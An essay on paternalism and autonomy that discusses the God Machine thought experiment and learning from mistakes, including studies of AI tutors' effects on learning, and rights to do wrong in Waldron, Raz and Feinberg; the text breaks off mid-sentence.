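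*Moral Bio-Enhancement, Freedom, Value, And The Parity Principle* (Pugh, 2017) offers another reading of Harris, in which people are fully responsible only if their decisions make a difference to what happens. If a man decides not to kill his rival, the rival lives, but under the God Machine the rival would have lived whatever the man decided. This is true, but it isn't enough to support Harris's argument. If a police officer had been standing behind the door, ready to stop the attack, the rival would also have lived either way, and few people would deny that the man was responsible for his restraint.

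### Freedom weighed against the victims

In a passage quoted in the review *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, Savulescu and Persson also argue that even if the machine takes away some freedom, the absence of victims would outweigh the loss. The law already forbids murder, and the machine only makes it impossible. The same review quotes the philosopher David DeGrazia, who warns against exaggerating the value of freedom and says that moral behaviour is extremely important however free it is.

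Persson and Savulescu later conceded more about freedom. In *Enharrisment* (2016), they say that interventions such as the God Machine undermine freedom and are not moral enhancement. They think moral enhancement strengthens a person's motivation to do right, for example by increasing her sympathy, while the machine leaves her character unchanged and takes away an ability. They still think the machine might be justified, because freedom has to be balanced against other values such as well-being.

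Harris accuses them of back-pedalling. In 2008 they had called for moral enhancement strong enough to "ensure" that nobody would use weapons of mass destruction, and said it should be compulsory if it were safe. He has a point about that article, but their view of the machine has changed less. Savulescu and colleagues had already described the would-be murderer as experiencing complete freedom "though she has not been free".

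After this concession, the main disagreement is over premise 5, that freedom is at least as precious as life. Harris says he would not wish to give up freedom for survival, and hopes he would have the courage to act on this. But he is talking about his own survival, and the God Machine protects other people. Preferring to die rather than lose one's own freedom is not a reason to let someone else die so that a murderer can keep his freedom.

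Persson and Savulescu make a similar point with a speech from Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*. Ivan Karamazov describes parents who tormented their small daughter and asks why people should have to know good and evil "when it costs so much". It is hard to give Ivan an answer that the girl could accept, so premise 5 looks false for the gravest wrongs.

### Little Alex

Michael Hauskeller defends Harris's side with an example from Anthony Burgess's novel *A Clockwork Orange* (1962). Alex, a violent teenager, undergoes the Ludovico technique, a treatment that makes him sick whenever he attempts violence. The prison chaplain protests that Alex can no longer make moral choices, and Hauskeller agrees that Alex has lost something valuable. In *Is It Desirable to Be Able to Do the Undesirable?* (2017), he accepts the awkward consequence that a world where people are free to do evil, and some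 do, can be better than one where nobody is free to.

Pugh, following John McMillan, thinks the chaplain misdescribes the treatment. Alex can still decide to hit someone, but the nausea stops him from doing it, so he has lost freedom of action, not freedom of choice. To take away his freedom of choice, the doctors would have had to change his feelings so that he never decided on violence. That is closer to what the God Machine does, though Alex, unlike the people it controls, knows that someone has tampered with him and can resent it.

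Pugh adds that the two freedoms are hard to separate in practice, because people base their decisions on what they think they can do. A boy who expects to be sick whenever he raises his fist may eventually stop considering it.

John Danaher's *Moral Enhancement and Moral Freedom* (2018) disputes Hauskeller's view that the moral freedom Alex has lost is good in itself. Danaher thinks moral freedom is more like a catalyst, which makes good deeds better and bad deeds worse but has no value of its own. A gift is worth more if the giver could have kept the money, and a killing is worse if the killer could have held back. On this view, whether freedom makes the world better depends on what people do with it. Alex used his to beat up strangers, so it made his conduct worse.

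Danaher's account fits these examples better than Hauskeller's does, since it is hard to see how the murderer's freedom makes anything about a murder good. But the God Machine still has a drawback on Danaher's account. Many people have been angry enough to hurt someone badly and have held back. If freedom makes good deeds better, their restraint was worth something extra, and the machine would remove that too. The loss seems small next to a murder, though it affects many more people.

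### The person who would never do it

Some people cannot do wrong in the sense that they would never consider it. Diéguez and Véliz argue that a morally well-educated person, for whom serious wrongdoing is a remote option, is no less free than a criminal. They cite Aristotle's view that a truly virtuous person does the right thing without inner conflict. They also point out that better schooling, living standards and institutions have made homicide much rarer in Europe over the last few centuries, and that it would be absurd to say Europeans have lost freedom as a result.

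They are right about education, and their argument seriously challenges the view that freedom requires temptation. It also supports some kinds of moral enhancement. Savulescu and colleagues imagine James, a judge who grew up among racists and knows that this still biases his sentencing. He dislikes the bias and would take a drug that weakened it. It would be strange to call him less free afterwards, since the drug would help him judge as he already wants to.

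Diéguez and Véliz cite an experiment in which researchers passed a weak electric current through the brains of 60 Dutch students and found that it reduced their bias against Moroccan names. Harris had objected that such methods bypass reasoning and act directly on people's attitudes. Diéguez and Véliz accept that the current bypassed the students' reasoning but think it gave them more control over their reactions. One small experiment on reactions to names can't show much about moral character, but it illustrates how something could bypass a person's reasoning without working against her.

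But the argument from education doesn't extend to the God Machine. Philosophers who think people can be free even if every event has a cause often say that a person could have acted otherwise if she would have done so had she decided to. A kind woman passes this test, because if she did decide to poison her neighbour, nothing would stop her. She fails it under the God Machine, because the machine would reverse her decision before she could act. Unlike the kind woman, a would-be murderer stopped by the machine refrains because of someone else's values rather than her own.

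### A machine that stops only ruinous investments

Suppose a similar machine watches over the woman who wants to open a restaurant. It stops only ruinous investments, and its designers count an 80 percent chance of failure as ruinous.

If she studies the figures and decides against the restaurant, the machine does nothing. The decision is hers, as Frankfurt's case suggests, and she deserves credit for her prudence. If she decides to go ahead, the machine changes her mind, and she believes she changed it herself. A blocked transfer would restrict only her actions, as the nausea restricts Alex's, but the machine also takes away her cognitive autonomy because it replaces her decision.

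Savulescu and colleagues say that their arguments also apply to imprudent behaviour that damages health, and they have a reply that might apply to the woman's decision about her savings. On their account, an autonomous choice must rest on a rational desire, which is one that a person has when she knows the relevant available facts, makes no relevant errors of logic and vividly imagines what each option would be like. Stopping someone from acting on an irrational desire therefore need not reduce her autonomy. If the woman wants the restaurant only because she thinks most new restaurants last, the machine would not reduce her autonomy by stopping her.

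That argument seems too hasty. Her choice may not be fully autonomous, but the machine cannot make it more autonomous by reversing it, whereas the adviser can by telling her the figure. Savulescu and colleagues say that correcting a false belief may be preferable where it is practicable. Their standard is also very demanding. Few people vividly imagine every alternative before they marry or move house, so a machine that was free to reverse every irrational choice could run most of their lives. If the woman knows the odds, has pictured the failure and still wants to try, the machine reduces her autonomy even on this account.

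The other defences of the God Machine also work less well for investments. Few people plan a murder, but many want to take a large gamble with their money or career, so the machine would step in far more often. Persson and Savulescu justify the machine because it protects victims from harm, but here the only person at risk is the woman herself. Her investment could also succeed. If a hundred women made the same investment at the same odds, the machine would prevent about 20 successful restaurants along with 80 failures.

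Danaher's catalyst doesn't carry over neatly from morality to prudence either. A successful restaurant is probably a greater achievement if its owner took the risk knowingly. But a failure she knowingly risked is not obviously worse for her than one somebody else caused, and she may find it easier to live with. If so, freedom improves the good outcome without making the bad one worse, and we have more reason to protect it in her case than in Alex's.

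The machine would be much less troubling if she had asked for the restraint in advance, as Odysseus did. Sparrow otherwise opposes such technology but accepts that people may, within limits, restrain their later selves this way.

If a machine stops a woman from opening her own restaurant, and nobody has asked her, she remains free in nearly everything else, including whether to buy a car or take a job in someone else's kitchen. Diéguez and Véliz imagine a woman called Jane shopping with one dollar, first in a shop with 99 items and then in one with 100. Hardly anyone would think the hundredth item made Jane noticeably freer. But the woman who wants a restaurant may have wanted it for thirty years, so a machine that removes only that option may still remove the one she cares about most.

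The loss of the freedom to choose wrongly is easy to overlook because a person who is never stopped looks like a person who cannot be stopped. A cautious neighbour who keeps her money in the bank all her life would never be stopped by a machine that prevents bad choices, but it would stop her if she ever wanted to open a restaurant. She manages her money by her own judgement, but like the man in Locke's example who willingly stays in a locked room, she is not free to do otherwise.

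No society offers complete freedom from being stopped, so that would be too much to ask. Courts can freeze accounts and banks can refuse loans. Whether the woman has a right against her bank's interference is a separate question, but she can argue with the bank, complain to a regulator or take her money elsewhere. She can do these things only because she knows that the bank has refused her. The investment machine hides its interventions, so she would see no reason to complain and would never find out if it had misjudged her restaurant.

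## What do people gain and lose by making their own mistakes?

If a 60-year-old woman put her savings into opening a restaurant and it failed, she would learn something, but at her age and without her savings she might never get to use the lesson.

Mill thought that one of the main reasons to let people choose was that it gives them practice in choosing. In *On Liberty* he writes that "the mental and moral, like the muscular powers, are improved only by being used". This is a causal claim, so evidence can support or undermine it.

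Even if the claim is true, it doesn't follow that others should leave people alone. Lifting weights builds muscle, but a sensible lifter has someone standing by to catch the bar. For Mill's claim to protect a particular bad choice, all of these would have to be true as well:

- The person finds out that the choice was bad, and why.
- She will face similar choices later.
- She could not have learned the same thing more cheaply, from advice, from other people's failures or from a smaller mistake.
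- Blocking the choice would cost her practice that she needs.
- The lesson is worth more than the damage.

Blocking a single choice may deprive a person of very little practice. If the bank refuses the transfer after the woman has spent six months on a business plan, she has already done most of the thinking and loses only the result that would have shown how good her thinking was. But if she knows that the bank will catch every serious mistake, she may never bother with the plan. Mill's argument is therefore stronger against a permanent policy of overriding people than against a single override.

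### Learning from errors

People usually remember a right answer better if they first got it wrong, as long as somebody then corrects them. Psychologists such as B. F. Skinner once assumed that making an error would entrench it, but Metcalfe and her colleagues (2024) report that experiments have largely failed to support this.

Nate Kornell, Matthew Hays and Robert Bjork found that a wrong guess can help people learn the right answer in *Unsuccessful Retrieval Attempts Enhance Subsequent Learning* (2009). People studied some pairs of words, such as "whale" and "mammal", for 13 seconds. For other pairs, they saw only the first word, spent eight seconds guessing the second, and then saw the answer for five seconds. They remembered more of the pairs they had guessed wrongly, although they had seen both words together for less than half as long.

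Metcalfe and her colleagues tried a similar idea with two year groups preparing for New York State's algebra exam. Some pupils had eight ordinary lessons. Others took short tests in four of the sessions and spent the other four going over their errors with the teacher. The second group learned more for each hour of teaching. The benefit was greatest with teachers who got pupils to discuss why they had gone wrong, and smaller with those who concentrated on the correct solution.

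The learning scientist Manu Kapur gives students problems he expects them to fail to solve. In *Productive Failure in Learning Math* (2014), he had Indian ninth-graders try to work out their own measure of how much a set of numbers varies before anyone taught them the standard deviation. Other students had the lesson first and then the problems. Both groups learned to do the calculation, but those who had tried the problems first understood the concept better and were better at applying it to new problems.

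*When Problem Solving Followed by Instruction Works* (Sinha and Kapur, 2021) combined 166 comparisons, from 53 studies, of students who attempted problems before instruction and students who were taught first. Those who attempted problems first did better by 0.36 standard deviations, which would move an average student to about the 64th percentile. The youngest pupils, from roughly second to fifth grade, did not benefit.

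These results support Mill, but they come from unusually forgiving conditions, in which a wrong guess carried no penalty and a teacher or a screen soon supplied the answer. When failure hurts a little more, people may stop paying attention. In *Not Learning From Failure* (2019), Lauren Eskreis-Winkler and Ayelet Fishbach asked people questions with only two possible answers, so that being told "wrong" was as informative as being told "right". Across five experiments with 1,674 people, participants learned less when told they were wrong than when told they were right. They learned just as much from other people's failures as from their successes, which suggests that wounded pride was the obstacle.

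People learn from some costly mistakes outside the laboratory. Sumit Agarwal and colleagues, in *Learning in the Credit Card Market* (2008), studied four million monthly credit card statements. Cardholders who paid a penalty or cash-advance fee one month were about 40 percent less likely to pay one the next month, and fees fell by 75 percent over the first three years of an account. But cardholders also forgot some of what they learned, with the effect of each lesson fading by about 10 percent a month.

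People seem to learn much less from a failed business than from card fees. *Performance Persistence in Entrepreneurship* (Gompers et al., 2010) followed founders who had raised venture capital. Those who had succeeded before had a 30 percent chance of succeeding with their next company, compared with 22 percent for those who had failed and 21 percent for first-time founders. The comparison is rough, because founders who raise money again after a failure are not typical of everyone who fails. Still, the difference makes sense, because a late fee has one cause and appears on the next statement, while a restaurant owner sees only that the business failed, which could be because of the rent, the menu, the chef or a new bypass.

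### When a machine does the work

If effort and error build skill, people who get their answers without either should do worse on their own. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested this with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. In each of four maths sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils practised on problems, and then they took an exam without help. During practice, some classes had only their books and notes. Others had a chatbot that resembled ChatGPT and ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. A third group had a version that was told to give hints but not the answer, and was supplied with the correct solutions and teachers' notes on common mistakes.

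Pupils with the plain chatbot scored 48 percent higher during practice than those with only books, and pupils with the hint version scored 127 percent higher. In the exam, the plain chatbot's users scored 17 percent lower than the books-only group, while the hint version had no measurable effect.

Bastani and colleagues think pupils with the plain chatbot learned less mainly because they used it as a crutch, not because of its errors, although it gave correct answers only about half the time. The most common message they sent it was "What is the answer?" These pupils did not think they had learned less, which is a reason to doubt that people will stop using a tool once it starts to weaken their judgement.

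Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found a similar effect in adults after about ten minutes. In the larger of their two experiments with fractions, some people had a chatbot for 11 problems and then lost it without warning. They solved 71 percent of the last three problems, against 77 percent for people who had worked alone throughout. The gap was wider in a reading test, 76 percent against 89 percent, and people who had lost the chatbot were also more likely to skip questions. The researchers tested everyone immediately, so the effect may have worn off within the hour.

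How people used the chatbot seems to have mattered. Those who said they had mainly asked it for answers solved 65 percent of the final fraction problems, while those who said they had asked for hints solved 76 percent, about the same as people who had worked alone. The two groups had done about equally well on an earlier test. But they chose how to use the chatbot, so the people who asked for hints may simply have cared more about learning.

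University trials of AI tools have produced conflicting results. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (Jing Liu, Tracy Sweet and colleagues, 2026) compared sections of the same course and found that access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) found that inviting instructors to design AI tools for their own classes raised scores in exams without AI by 0.32 standard deviations. Most of these instructors made students attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before they saw an answer. That may be why the tools helped, but the trial was too small to distinguish the effects of different designs.

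People can evidently learn with help from a machine, and they do not always have to struggle first. Fischer, Rau and Rilke, in *How Unrestricted AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning*, describe an experiment with 334 university students preparing for an economics exam. Students with an AI tutor did better than students with only a textbook, and those who could use the tutor from the start did better than those who had to study alone first. *StudentBench* (2026) found that AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains on the GRE, an entrance exam for graduate school.

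The effect of help after a mistake is especially relevant to Mill. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 6,000 pupils in Tennessee, some of whom had an AI tutor that avoided giving direct answers. After a mistake, pupils with the tutor took longer over each question but were more likely to get the next attempt right. A week later, those who had also needed three correct answers in a row before moving on scored about three percentage points higher on one part of the test, though this could be chance. Many pupils ignore such help. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) studied another AI tutor and found that the median student sent it a message in only 17 percent of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake.

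People who already have a skill may lose it too. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help them spot growths in the bowel. In examinations without the AI, the doctors found at least one growth in 28.4 percent of patients before it was introduced and 22.4 percent afterwards. This is weaker evidence than a randomised trial because the patients were different people and the clinics may have changed in other ways.

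Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin ran a randomised trial, in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), with 52 programmers learning an unfamiliar set of coding tools. Those with an AI assistant did not finish significantly faster, and they averaged 50 percent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 percent for those without one.

These studies suggest that people lose skill when they get an answer without working for it, but can gain skill when help makes them think. An override is the extreme case of getting an answer without work, because the person doesn't even have to ask. An adviser who shows the woman why restaurants fail is closer to the tutor who gives hints. Some designers of advice tools now make users commit to an answer before they see the tool's.

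However, working with fractions and finding bowel growths are very different from deciding how to live. Nobody has randomly assigned adults to have their main decisions made for them for ten years and then tested their judgement. Losing a skill also matters only if the person will need it, and few people regret that calculators have made them slower at long division. Judgement is harder to do without, because people need it to decide whom to trust. For example, a woman who has never managed her own money will find it hard to tell a good financial adviser from a bad one.

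### What people will pay to keep control

People may want to make their own decisions even when doing so teaches them nothing. Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Holger Herz found a way to measure this preference in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (2014). In their game, one player could choose a project or hand the choice to a partner with somewhat different interests. The first player stated the minimum effort the partner would have to guarantee to be given the choice. At that minimum, keeping the choice and handing it over should have been equally attractive to the first player.

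The experimenters then turned both situations into plain lotteries, with the same chances and payments but no decision to make, and asked the same players what each lottery was worth to them. On average, the players valued the lottery that matched giving the decision away about 17 percent more. Players who cared only about money would have valued the two lotteries equally, so these players had been giving up that much value to stay in charge.

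This is good evidence that most people value control for its own sake, but it doesn't show what they like about it. In a later experiment, *Decision Rights: Freedom, Power, and Interference* (2017), Claudia Neri and Hendrik Rommeswinkel concluded that people mainly disliked having someone else interfere in their outcomes, and found no sign that people valued the act of choosing itself. If that is right, these experiments support a right to be left alone more than they support Mill's view that people flourish by choosing.

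In some settings, people also place little value on keeping control. *Beyond algorithm aversion* (Schaap and Bosse, 2025) reports three experiments with about 210 people each (the abstract gives a total of 841). Participants chose between a human expert and an algorithm, which varied in the return they offered on an investment and in whether they asked for the participant's approval or invested the money automatically. With imaginary money, the size of the return accounted for about 46 percent of the variation in people's preferences and control for about 3 percent. With a real pound to invest, control made no detectable difference.

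In the third experiment, which was about dating, the order reversed, and having the final say mattered more than accuracy. Whether people had the final say over a match accounted for about 28 percent of the variation in preferences, and the accuracy of the matchmaking for about 18 percent. People plausibly care more about choosing a partner than about choosing a share, but the two settings are not strictly comparable. The gap between a 3 percent and a 21 percent return may simply be more impressive than the gap between 75 and 95 percent accuracy.

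Someone who invests a pound ends up with £1.21 at the higher return rather than £1.03, about 17 percent more. A person with the average taste for control in Bartling's game would have found it hard to choose between the extra money and the final say. Most of Schaap and Bosse's participants clearly did not. So there is probably no single price of control, and a figure from one setting is a poor guide to what the woman would pay to make her own decision about a restaurant she has wanted for thirty years. The participants who gave up control also chose to do so, as people do when they hire a fund manager, whereas someone whose bank overrules her loses the decision without choosing to.

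Most surveys about algorithms measure something other than the wish to stay in control, though they are sometimes cited as evidence of it. In *On Preferring People to Algorithms*, Kaiser, Sunstein and Reisch (2025) presented ten decisions, most of them involving serious risks, to representative samples in six countries. A strong majority in every country preferred a human decider to an algorithm. A short explanation of the data behind the algorithm cut that majority by 11 percentage points. The human decider was usually an expert, however, so respondents could prefer the human every time without wanting to decide anything themselves.

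### Choices that change the chooser

The exercise argument applies only weakly to a woman of 60 who will open at most one restaurant, but a different argument may fit her case better. The philosopher L. A. Paul, in *Transformative Experience* (2014), describes experiences that teach people something they could not have learned otherwise and also change what they care about. Her main example is having a child. A man who has never wanted children cannot know what it would be like to love his own, and if he has one he may come to care much less about the things that made him hesitate.

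Farbod Akhlaghi asks what this means for friends and relatives who want to intervene. In *Transformative Experience and the Right to Revelatory Autonomy* (2022), he argues roughly as follows:

1. Before a transformative choice, nobody can know what the experience will be like for the chooser or what she will value afterwards.
2. Others therefore cannot justify stopping her by saying that she will be worse off.
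3. Making oneself into the person one becomes, through one's own choices, is valuable in itself.
4. People therefore have a right to discover by their own choices who they will become, and others may interfere only if something outweighs that right.

Under Akhlaghi's argument, the woman is entitled to find out whether running a restaurant would turn her from a careful accountant into someone who loves noise and late nights, even if she chooses badly and never gets better at choosing. The argument also explains why people resent a parent interfering in their marriage more than in their mortgage.

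The argument is weakest where it moves from the first premise to the second. Elizabeth Harman, in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony* (2015), argues that people can learn from others that an experience will be good or bad for them without knowing what it will be like. People can have good reason to think heroin addiction would be bad for them without having been addicted. Richard Pettigrew has similarly argued that people can estimate how much they will value a new life by looking at how others like them have found it. The woman could talk to twenty people whose restaurants closed. If eighteen of them still regretted the venture five years later, her adviser would have important evidence about how she would feel if hers closed, even though she might turn out like the other two.

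A defender of Akhlaghi can reply that what other people came to value is a poor guide for someone whose own values will partly depend on what she chooses. This reply has some force, but it also applies to her own later judgment. If her later contentment is partly a product of the choice, it is weak evidence that she chose well, just as a cult member's happiness is weak evidence in favour of the cult.

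It is also unclear how much the idea of discovery adds. If the bank refuses the transfer, the woman will still become someone, perhaps a person who takes up sailing or stays angry for years, and she will still discover who that is, but she loses her part in bringing it about. The argument therefore depends mostly on the third premise, about making oneself. Whether someone accepts that premise depends on whether she already values running her own life or cares only about how it turns out.

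### When the lesson comes too late

People learn nothing from mistakes that kill them. Mill's argument from exercise therefore gives no reason to let a man who cannot swim go into deep water, and Akhlaghi's argument gives little more, because the man cannot make the discovery if he drowns. Addicts can learn a great deal from their addiction but be unable to act on it. Frankfurt's unwilling addict, for example, understands exactly what is wrong with taking the drug but takes it anyway.

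People discover other errors only when it is too late to correct them. A man who saves too little for retirement may not realize it until he is 68, and he will not have a second career in which to save more.

Other people might still learn from such mistakes. Mill thought a bad example does onlookers more good than harm, because it usually shows the painful consequences along with the misconduct. In Kapur's second experiment, students who examined other students' failed attempts before the lesson learned more than those who had the lesson first. But then the woman can also learn from other people's failures. Thousands of restaurants have already closed, and hers would add very little to what anyone could learn from them. It would also be hard to justify letting someone ruin herself mainly to educate her neighbours.

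The same mistake can also harm some people much more than others. Two women who each lose £80,000 on a restaurant may learn the same thing from it. A woman who started with £2 million would still have most of her money, but one who had nothing else might have to work at a supermarket till until she is 75.

Poorer people may also learn less from their mistakes. In the credit card study, people with higher incomes learned to avoid fees about twice as fast as those with lower incomes, and forgot half as quickly. This may be partly because some poorer cardholders knew a fee was coming but could not pay the bill. If so, their fees did not result from mistakes, and neither learning from them nor having someone override their decisions would have helped.

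There are options besides letting people fail and stopping them. Bankruptcy law lets people make large mistakes and start again, and limited companies let them start a business without risking their homes. The woman could also risk a smaller mistake first by running a food stall for one summer. That would teach her much of what she needs to know about suppliers, hours and customers, and her adviser can suggest it without taking the decision away from her.

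## Can there be a right to do what is wrong or foolish?

The woman may turn down the food stall and insist on the restaurant because the money is hers. She is claiming a right, which would hold even if her adviser were correct that the restaurant is a bad investment. This is different from saying that the restaurant will make her happier or teach her something.

Philosophers have mostly discussed such rights in cases of moral wrongdoing, where they are hardest to defend. People often say that someone acted wrongly but had a right to do so, which sounds like saying that the act was both forbidden and allowed.

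### Two meanings of "a right"

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron addressed this question in *A Right to Do Wrong* (1981). *Subjectivity and Fallibility in the Instrumental and Epistemic Defenses* (Wright, 2009) lists his examples, which include a lottery winner who gives nothing to charity and a man who is rude to people in a railway carriage. Both seem to act wrongly, yet both seem to have a right to do so without interference.

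The contradiction disappears once we separate two meanings of "a right". In one sense, having a right to do something means only having no duty to refrain from it. Nobody can have a right to do wrong in that sense, because people have a duty to refrain from wrong acts. The other sense is a claim-right, which places a duty on other people. The lottery winner may have a claim-right to his winnings, so that others must not take them from him, and still have a duty to give some away.

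According to lecture notes from Pomona College, Waldron thinks the examples seem to involve genuine rights to do things that are genuinely wrong. He therefore rejects the view that there is no real conflict because either the act is not wrong or the right does not exist. He adds that having a right to do something does not give anyone a reason to do it. In *The Right to Do Wrong*, a review of a book by Mark Osiel, Muñoz gives the example of a flu shot. If a friend says you should get one, you don't win the argument by replying that you have a right to decide what happens to your body. Similarly, "It's my money" may be a good answer to a bank that freezes the account, but it doesn't answer an adviser who says that the restaurant will probably fail.

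*Do Legitimate States Have a Right to Do Wrong?* (2021) quotes the political theorist William Galston, who pointed out that Waldron's thesis can cover only wrongs that do not violate other people's rights. The woman may have a right to be reckless with her own savings, but not to spend the money she is holding for her brother.

In a class recorded in Pomona College's *Rights to Do Wrong*, a student objected that Waldron had shown only a right against some kinds of interference. A man who says racist things may have a right not to be beaten for it, but others may still talk over him until nobody can hear him. The student is correct, but this does little to weaken Waldron's argument, because every claim-right rules out some kinds of interference and permits others. The woman's right might stop a court from taking over her accounts but still allow a landlord to refuse her the lease and her friends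 to argue with her every evening.

### Would protecting only good choices leave anything to choose?

So far, the argument shows only that a right to do wrong is possible. Waldron also argues that if people have moral rights at all, some of those rights must protect wrong acts. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. We defend a right by showing that choice within some range is important to a person's integrity and self-definition. We do not have to show that every act in the range is good.
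2. Every act is morally required, morally prohibited or morally indifferent.
3. Suppose that rights never protected prohibited acts. Where morality required one act, the alternatives would be prohibited, so a right would protect a single option, which is no choice at all.
4. Where morality required nothing, a right would protect only indifferent acts, which Waldron calls "the banalities and trivia of human life".
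5. Neither kind of right would do what rights are for, so rights must protect some wrong acts.

Wright illustrates the first step by imagining a woman who campaigns for a racist doctrine and stops listening to anyone who disagrees. Her speeches probably do nothing for her development. But they fall under a general right to free speech, which helps people find out what is true and direct their lives by it, so others should not silence her.

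Wright finds gaps in the later steps. The three categories leave out acts that people have some moral reason to do but no duty to do, such as being polite to strangers. If giving to charity is one of these, the lottery winner can choose a more or less generous option without doing wrong. Indifferent choices can also be important. Someone choosing between becoming a philosopher and joining the family business may break no moral rule either way, but the decision will shape the rest of her life. The same is true of a woman who chooses between a restaurant and a quiet retirement.

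Renee Jorgensen (2017), in *Revisiting the Right to Do Wrong*, similarly argues that autonomy does not require a right to do wrong, because people can develop their moral character by choosing among permissible acts, as long as some are morally better than others. They can also make themselves into different kinds of people by choosing among morally indifferent options that differ in other ways.

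These objections seem to defeat the claim that rights *must* protect wrong acts. A society that prevented all wrongdoing and nothing else would still leave people free to choose their work, friends, religion and hobbies.

### Caution, disagreement and spite

Jorgensen still has to explain why so many people believe in a right to do wrong. She attributes the belief to caution. Mistakenly interfering with someone carries a different risk from mistakenly leaving her alone, and if interfering is usually the worse mistake, people have reason to hold back even when they think an act is wrong.

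Wright describes how easily such mistakes happen when someone interferes for another person's good. The observer has to work out what he should do in the other person's position, and then whether that would be best for someone with her character. He must then predict how interference would affect him in her place, and how it would affect her. An error at any stage spoils the result, and people tend to mistake their own distaste for concern. Wright concludes that we do better with general rights than with separate judgements about each act, even though general rights will protect some wrong acts.

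Caution explains many cases, but probably not all of them. Suppose a daughter refuses, purely out of spite, to visit her dying father. Everyone involved, including her, knows that she is acting wrongly. It would still be wrong for her brothers to carry her to his bedside, however gently, partly because a forced visit would be worth little to him, but also because the decision seems to be hers.

Ori Herstein's *Defending the right to do wrong* (2012), which fits this case well, argues that people need some protected choice to do wrong if they are to lead autonomous lives and form their own moral characters. Herstein accepts that some objections limit how often such rights exist and how much they weigh, but denies that any shows the idea to be incoherent. This claim is more modest than Waldron's and more plausible. The daughter's right gives her brothers a strong reason not to force her, even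 if most wrong acts have no such protection.

Geoffrey Callaghan argues instead, in *A Revision on Waldron's Autonomy Defense of Moral Rights* (2022), that rights protect only acts about which people can reasonably disagree morally. On his view, nobody has a right to do what is unquestionably wrong, and an unquestionably permissible act does not normally need a right to protect it. The lottery winner would probably have a right to keep his money, because reasonable people disagree about how much the rich must give, but the spiteful daughter would probably have no right to act as she did.

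Callaghan's test gives a good reason for tolerance among people who disagree, but it works less well for acts that are unquestionably permissible, such as learning Spanish. If a man's family locks up his textbooks because they think learning Spanish is a waste of time, he needs a right against them as much as the lottery winner does.

### Raz on autonomy and the good

People may sometimes have a right to choose badly, but the legal philosopher Joseph Raz questioned what the freedom to do so is worth. Penner, in *Taking Raz Seriously*, quotes his answer: "Autonomy is valuable only if exercised in pursuit of the good." Penner explains that Raz separates autonomy as a capacity from autonomy as an achievement, which means using the capacity with reasonable success. A man who plans an elaborate swindle has the capacity, but Raz sees no value in his having chosen the swindle for himself.

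In *Freedom and Autonomy* (1986), a chapter of *The Morality of Freedom*, Raz defends a version of Mill's harm principle, on which the law may use coercion only to prevent harm, so governments may not forbid choices merely because they are worthless. He thinks governments should promote good lives by keeping many worthwhile options available. *The Unorthodox Liberalism of Joseph Raz* adds that, in Raz's view, the law should discourage victimless immoral acts but should not make them crimes. For example, a government could subsidise theatres and not casinos, but it could not imprison people for gambling.

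Raz has two main reasons for this. First, coercion usually insults a person by treating her as someone who cannot run her own life. Second, criminal punishment is indiscriminate. A prison sentence for gambling stops a man from gambling, but also from working, seeing his friends and doing almost everything else that makes his autonomy valuable.

The second reason does not apply to every override. A bank that blocks one transfer to a restaurant leaves the woman free to do everything else she could do before. Only the first reason clearly counts against the bank, and people disagree about how insulting a refused payment is. Raz's argument is therefore much stronger against criminal law than against a narrow intervention without punishment.

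Raz also gives more protection to the informed restaurateur than to the envious one. Running a restaurant is worthwhile even if it will probably fail, so it matters that the woman chose it herself. If her only aim is to make her former colleagues jealous for a season, he would see little or no value in her autonomy here, although he would still object to threatening her with prison.

Raz claims that autonomy has value only in pursuit of the good and that bad options do not matter to it. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* concludes that both claims are too strong. Wall also disagrees with Raz, arguing in *Autonomy and Options* that some people need access to immoral options to have an adequate range of choices. A possible example is a man who stays to care for his sick wife. Leaving her might be wrong, but if a law made it impossible, he could not show her or himself that he was staying by choice.

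### From wrong choices to foolish ones

A right to be foolish is easier to defend than a right to do wrong. A woman who makes a bad investment with her own money does not normally break any duty, so there is no contradiction in saying she has a right to make it. Usually, no one else can complain that her freedom harmed them either. Waldron's list of what rights protect includes acts that are "stupid" and "tasteless". Wall (2023), in *Rights to Do Wrongs*, also treats foolish and wrongful choices together, and says that liberty includes a right to make foolish choices, some of which are wrongful.

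Feinberg's argument about prudence resembles Waldron's argument about morality. In *Harm to Self* (1986), he imagines a rule that lets people make only choices that are neither harmful to themselves nor morally improper, by standards that do not depend on what they want. People would then be free to choose only when the choice mattered little, and if the standards were strict, there would be hardly any such cases.

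Most paternalists want something milder. A rule that blocked only investments with an 80 percent chance of failure would leave the woman thousands of other ways to spend her savings. Feinberg's argument shows that a very strict paternalism would be intolerable, but it has little bearing on a rule like this. His main case against mild paternalism is based on the idea of personal sovereignty.

### Feinberg's personal sovereignty

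Feinberg compares a person to an independent country. A country may run its economy badly, but its neighbours do not gain the right to govern it by proving they would do better. He thinks people have the same kind of authority over decisions that mainly and directly affect only themselves.

Almost every decision affects someone else. Feinberg gives the example of a bachelor who drinks himself into a stupor every evening but goes to work fresh every morning. His drinking saddens his colleagues and sets a bad example, and he would do more for the economy if he earned money in the evenings. Feinberg thinks these effects are too indirect to justify stopping him. It would be preposterous, he says, for one country to invade another for doing too little to stimulate world trade. By this standard, the distress that the woman's failure would cause her friends does not justify their stopping her. They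 would have a better case if her savings were also paying for her mother's care.

Sovereignty does not oblige other people to help. If a patient wants an operation and a surgeon is willing to do it, Feinberg thinks the state violates the patient's autonomy by forbidding it as imprudent. A surgeon may still refuse to operate. Similarly, a bank violates the woman's sovereignty if it refuses to release her own money, but not if it declines to give her a loan.

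Feinberg distinguishes four views about how a person's right to decide relates to her own good:

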